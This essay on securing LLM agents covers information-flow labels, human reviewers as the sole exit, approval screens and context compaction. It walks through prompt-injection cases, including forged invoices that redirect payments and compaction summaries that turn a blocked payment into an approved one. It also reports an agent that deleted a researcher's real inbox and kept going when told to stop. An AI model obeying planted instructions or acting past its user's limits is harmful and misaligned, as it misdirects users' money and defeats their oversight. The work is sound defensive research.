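A planted instruction can fool the separate model, but it can send the planner at most one bit. If the checker instead chooses among three possible tasks, the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The arithmetic is the same as for 16 fixed replies, except that the attacker is now the sender. Costa and colleagues left this restriction on answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the FIDES results don't show how well it works.

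Counting bits is less informative for integrity than for secrecy. An attacker gains almost nothing by learning one bit of a 256-bit key, but controlling one bit that decides whether the agent makes a payment may be worth the whole payment. The risk depends on what the planner does with each possible answer, so a designer can go through the answers and ask whether it would be acceptable for an attacker to choose each one.

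The data passed to tools also needs protection, not just the planner. In the calendar example, the attacker can't change which tool the agent calls, but can choose the date and the participants, because these details go from the email to the calendar without passing through the planner. For a calendar this may be tolerable. Girrens and Wang describe a worse case, in which a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains the attacker's account number, so the agent follows the steps the user intended but pays the attacker. SPA therefore keeps the "untrusted" label on everything it stores, and on Tuesday it refuses to use the number for a payment.

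It would also refuse a genuine invoice. Both successful attacks on Randori had this form. The user told the agent to read a text file and pay whatever it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file with another payment request. Randori's program had endorsed the file's contents, which it had to do to carry out the task. When Garby and colleagues removed the permission to endorse, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer complete the legitimate task either. A label records only where a file came from, so something else has to judge the contents to accept the right file and refuse the forged one.

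## An LLM agent whose only exit is a human reviewer

Many agents ask a person before they do anything that outsiders can see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work and 68% ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened. If a person approves every outgoing action, that person takes the sanitizer's place, and the policy becomes

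Records → Agent → Reviewer → Outside.

Records holds the secrets, and Outside is whoever receives what the agent sends.

Telling the agent to wait for approval isn't enough to rule out the arrow Agent → Outside. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to read. For the reviewer to be the only exit, software outside the model has to block each action until the reviewer approves it.

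### A total on the screen and a table in the file

Suppose a company's agent prepares a report for an outside auditor, who may learn the total that customers paid in March but not what each of them paid. The agent asks a reviewer for approval, and the screen shows "Total: 100. Send to the auditor?" By mistake, the agent has attached its working file, which contains the full table of payments. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with the total and approves.

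Let h1 be the action where Records stores payments of 40 and 60, and h2 the action where it stores 10 and 90. Let p be the agent's request and r the reviewer's approval, which sends the file.

| | Run "h1 p r" | Run "h2 p r" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's view just before r | blank, "Total: 100" | blank, "Total: 100" |
| Outside's final observation | 40 and 60 | 10 and 90 |

TA-security accepts this release. After the first run, Outside's tree of permitted knowledge is

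(ε,(ε,(ε,ε,h1),p),r),

and after the second it has h2 in place of h1. The trees differ, so Outside may observe different tables. The reviewer was permitted to know the payments, and for TA-security that is enough.

TO-security rejects it, because Outside may learn only what the reviewer had seen before approving. Both runs give Outside the same value:

to(h1 p r, Outside) = (nothing, blank "Total: 100", r) = to(h2 p r, Outside).

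Outside nevertheless reads 40 and 60 after one run and 10 and 90 after the other. The system would satisfy ITO-security if the approval itself opened the file on the reviewer's screen, even though the reviewer would then see the file too late to stop the release.

There are two ways to repair the system. It can show the reviewer the whole file before asking, or it can send only the text that is on the screen.

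Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, study almost the same case. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send a file built from raw invoice rows. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request breaks the user's rule only because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier. A reviewer therefore needs to see the file, its history and the original restriction, particularly if somebody else set the restriction or the reviewer set it hours earlier.

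### What an approval has to cover

If the agent chooses the recipient, the same comparison of runs shows that the screen must also include the address. Without it, the reviewer's view is the same whether the report goes to the auditor or to a competitor. What the competitor sees then depends on something the reviewer didn't know, so the system isn't TO-secure.

The approval prompt can also leave out an action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, permits whatever code that script contains, and a reviewer who hasn't opened the script can't see what it will do.

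The payload must also stay the same between review and release. If the agent edits the file after the reviewer has read it, the new version isn't in the reviewer's view, and sending it violates TO-security. But TO-security permits the release of anything the reviewer has seen. If the reviewer refuses the full table and then approves a file with only the total, a system that sends the table instead is still TO-secure.

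In practice, the system therefore needs more than TO-security. The reviewer must see the exact payload, recipient and effect, and the approval must cover only these. Hossain and colleagues apply a similar rule in their approval screen, which takes the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of the agent's calls rather than from the agent's own description. The system checks again if any of them changes after the review.

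Approving a plan can't replace reviewing the file, because the file doesn't exist yet when the reviewer approves the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for one decision on an outline of the work instead of a decision at every step, which saves the reviewer time.

### A release that works once

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, comes close to this requirement. Agent libOS is a layer of software between an agent and the files, networks and tools it uses. It labels data by sensitivity and integrity, and a combination of several pieces gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity among them. The system's operator, not the model, keeps a list of destinations and the most sensitive data that each may receive. For some destinations, data above the normal level can go out only if a person grants a release for that one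 message. The release specifies

- the agent process that is acting and the operation it wants to perform,
- the destination, and the current version of the list of destinations,
- a digest of the payload, which is a short code that changes if the content does,
- the versions of the files and other objects from which the payload came,
- the labels, the limits of the task and a deadline.

The agent can use the release once and can't pass it on. As in SecureClaw, the software checks these details again immediately before sending. If a crash makes it unclear whether the message went out, the release counts as used and the software doesn't resend automatically.

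This is much narrower than a release under IP-security, where one act by the downgrader covers everything that came before it. The data keep their labels after a release, so the next message needs a new release. The reviewer's consent is only one of several conditions. It doesn't give the agent permissions it lacks, and agreeing to disclose a file doesn't make its contents trustworthy.

A digest fixes which bytes may leave, whether or not anybody has read them. The preview on the reviewer's screen therefore has to show everything the digest covers. If it showed only "Total: 100", a release for the digest of the full table would be exact but would still violate TO-security.

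Zhang treats the person who grants releases as a trusted part of the system and claims no general noninterference theorem. The design governs messages that pass through the software. It doesn't limit what outsiders can infer from the choice or timing of those messages, and it can't stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives. In Zhang's tests, unauthorised effects and wrongly refused actions each numbered 0 out of 119, but these figures describe one configuration and don't estimate failure rates elsewhere.

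### Approval as a temporary change of policy

One can also describe an approval as a change in the policy. Normally the policy has no arrow Agent → Outside. The reviewer's approval adds it, and the agent's next message removes it. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, by Eggert and van der Meyden, develops a theory of dynamic policies, whose arrows depend on the actions so far.

They found that these policies have two reasonable readings. In the permissive reading, an arrow grants a permission that nothing else can override. In the prohibitive reading, a missing arrow is a ban that can cancel an arrow elsewhere in the policy.

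An adapted version of their example shows how the readings can differ. The reviewer's action r opens the arrow Agent → Outside. The reviewer has no arrow to anyone, perhaps because the company keeps its reviews confidential. The agent uses action a to try to send a message, and Outside observes 1 if the message arrives and 0 otherwise.

| Run | Outside observes | Permissive value for Outside | Prohibitive value for Outside |
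|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | ε | ε |
| r a | 1 | (ε,ε,a) | ε |

The permissive reading changes the function ta to check whether the arrow is present when the action occurs. The arrow is present after r, so Outside may learn that the agent has acted, and the system is secure under this reading. But a message arrives only after an approval, so Outside also learns that the reviewer has acted. The policy has no arrow or chain of arrows from Reviewer to Outside, so the system is insecure under the prohibitive reading.

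The prohibitive reading lets information pass only if the sender and recipient could establish that the arrow is present by pooling what the policy permits them to know. The policy permits neither Agent nor Outside to know about r, so even together they can't tell whether the arrow is present. Outside's value is ε after both runs, so this reading requires its observation to be the same after both.

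Eggert and van der Meyden call a policy local if the combined information of any two domains always determines whether there is an arrow between them. They proved that the readings agree for every system exactly when the policy is local, leaving aside arrows from domains that never act. A permanent arrow Reviewer → Agent makes the approval policy local, because the agent then learns of each decision. If approvals expire, the agent also needs an arrow from the clock.

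Withdrawing a permission can also reveal a secret. Suppose an agent may send messages to Outside until a security officer suspends it, and Outside must not learn about suspensions. Any message Outside receives then shows that the agent has not been suspended. In *Noninterference with Local Policies*, Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke call such a permission useless, because any use of it reveals something forbidden.

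An earlier definition by Leslie does not rule out this leak. Let s be the suspension and a the agent's message. For the run "s a", Leslie's purge deletes s but still applies the policy in force after the suspension, so it deletes a too. For the run "a", it keeps a. Because the purged runs differ, the definition allows Outside to observe different things after the two runs. Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke apply the policy to the remaining actions as if s had never happened. Both runs then purge to "a", so Outside must observe the same thing after both.

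The permissive reading is enough for most companies, because they won't mind if an auditor can tell that somebody approved a report. The prohibitive reading matters when the existence of a review or an investigation is itself secret.

Closing the arrow after one message limits how many messages go out, but under either reading a separate rule still has to limit their contents.

### When software compresses the conversation

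If permissions depend on what a person said earlier, the system needs a reliable record of it. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software uses compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier conversation and the agent continues from the summary.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied how compaction affects programs such as Progent, which use the user's latest message as approval and decide from it what the agent may do. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the software inserted the summary as a user message. A program that reads the latest user message may then treat the model's words as the user's.

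In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent about March spending. A transaction record contains a planted instruction to make a payment, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent permits the payment.

When the summary appeared as a user message, the new permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs, but the same text presented as tool output changed no permissions in 28 runs. In a larger test with a small model as the summariser, planted instructions succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and in 33 without any protection.

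In terms of dynamic policies, only the user's actions should enable this information flow. After compaction, an action by the model can enable it, and planted text can influence the model.

Better summaries help only up to a point. Let p_L be the probability that a program permits an action on the basis of a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it does so on the basis of a forged one. If the program sees only text, without reliable information about who wrote it, then

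p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between genuine and forged texts, which is the largest possible difference between a test's probability of accepting a genuine text and its probability of accepting a forged one. If it is 0.2, a program that accepts 90% of genuine records must accept at least 70% of forged ones. If the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, the program accepts both equally often.

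Fei and colleagues therefore keep the user's words separate from the summary. Their software attaches a cryptographic code to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. It also numbers the messages so that it can detect a missing one, such as a later cancellation. The agent still reads the summary, but the program that grants permissions reads only the user's messages and permits nothing if a check fails. In 40 attacked runs, none of the attacker's actions succeeded. The method can't verify an account number that the user told the agent to take from a document, because whether the number can be trusted depends on who wrote the document.

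A reviewer's approvals need the same protection, because a summary can easily turn "The auditor may have the total" into "the user approved the report". In Agent libOS, the release is a record outside the model's text, so rewriting the conversation doesn't change what the release covers.

### How often reviewers notice

Even with an exact screen and an exact release, the reviewer must pay attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the 97% isn't an error rate.

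To measure errors, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The number of earlier prompts seems to matter. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show it. The testers also weren't risking their own files, which may have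 made them less careful than usual. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

Yan's participants did better in a shorter task. In this preregistered study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The study compared three arrangements:

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
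|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model passed eight actions, the participant decided the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 on average | about 40% |

Participants who decided on every action still let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. Fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The rules group did worst because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. The comparison with the rules group is a little weaker than the other, because Yan recruited some participants for that group alone after random assignment had ended.

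Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing more helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
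| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The results support the requirement to show the exact action and its history, although doing so slowed decisions and led reviewers to refuse a few more legitimate requests. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens.

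In real use, unsafe requests rarely make up half of the total. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers kept the error rates of the best screen, they would stop about 8 of the 10 and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. Only about one refusal in 20 would be justified, and reviewers would probably learn to approve more readily.

Some users stop reviewing. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had told the agent to proceed without asking. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Skipping review adds the direct arrow from Agent to Outside that the policy leaves out.

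### What a person can add

One reason to use a human reviewer rather than a classifier is that the reviewer may know things no file mentions, such as that the auditor's contract ended yesterday or that a customer has asked for special discretion. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that oversight is one of the main ways to keep an agent's actions tied to what its user wants, and that actions with serious effects generally need a preview or explicit approval.

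Review also makes someone accountable for a release, which is fair only if that person could have known what was going out. A reviewer who approved "Total: 100" can hardly answer for a table that the screen didn't show, so accountability is another reason to insist on TO-security.

Reviewers do refuse harmful requests, at least in simulations. In Yan's study, 27 of the 34 people who decided on every action stopped the assistant from publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

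The argument against relying on a human reviewer is that reviewers run out of attention and may still feel confident when they do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed its silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Software can take over much of the routine work. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction. Out of 120 runs per agent, the monitor reduced the number with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases in which the monitor lacks evidence, with a statement of what is missing.

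That seems a better use of reviewers than having them repeat the software's checks. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. But the danger was visible in those commands themselves, and the experiment didn't test cases in which the reviewer has information that the software lacks. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.
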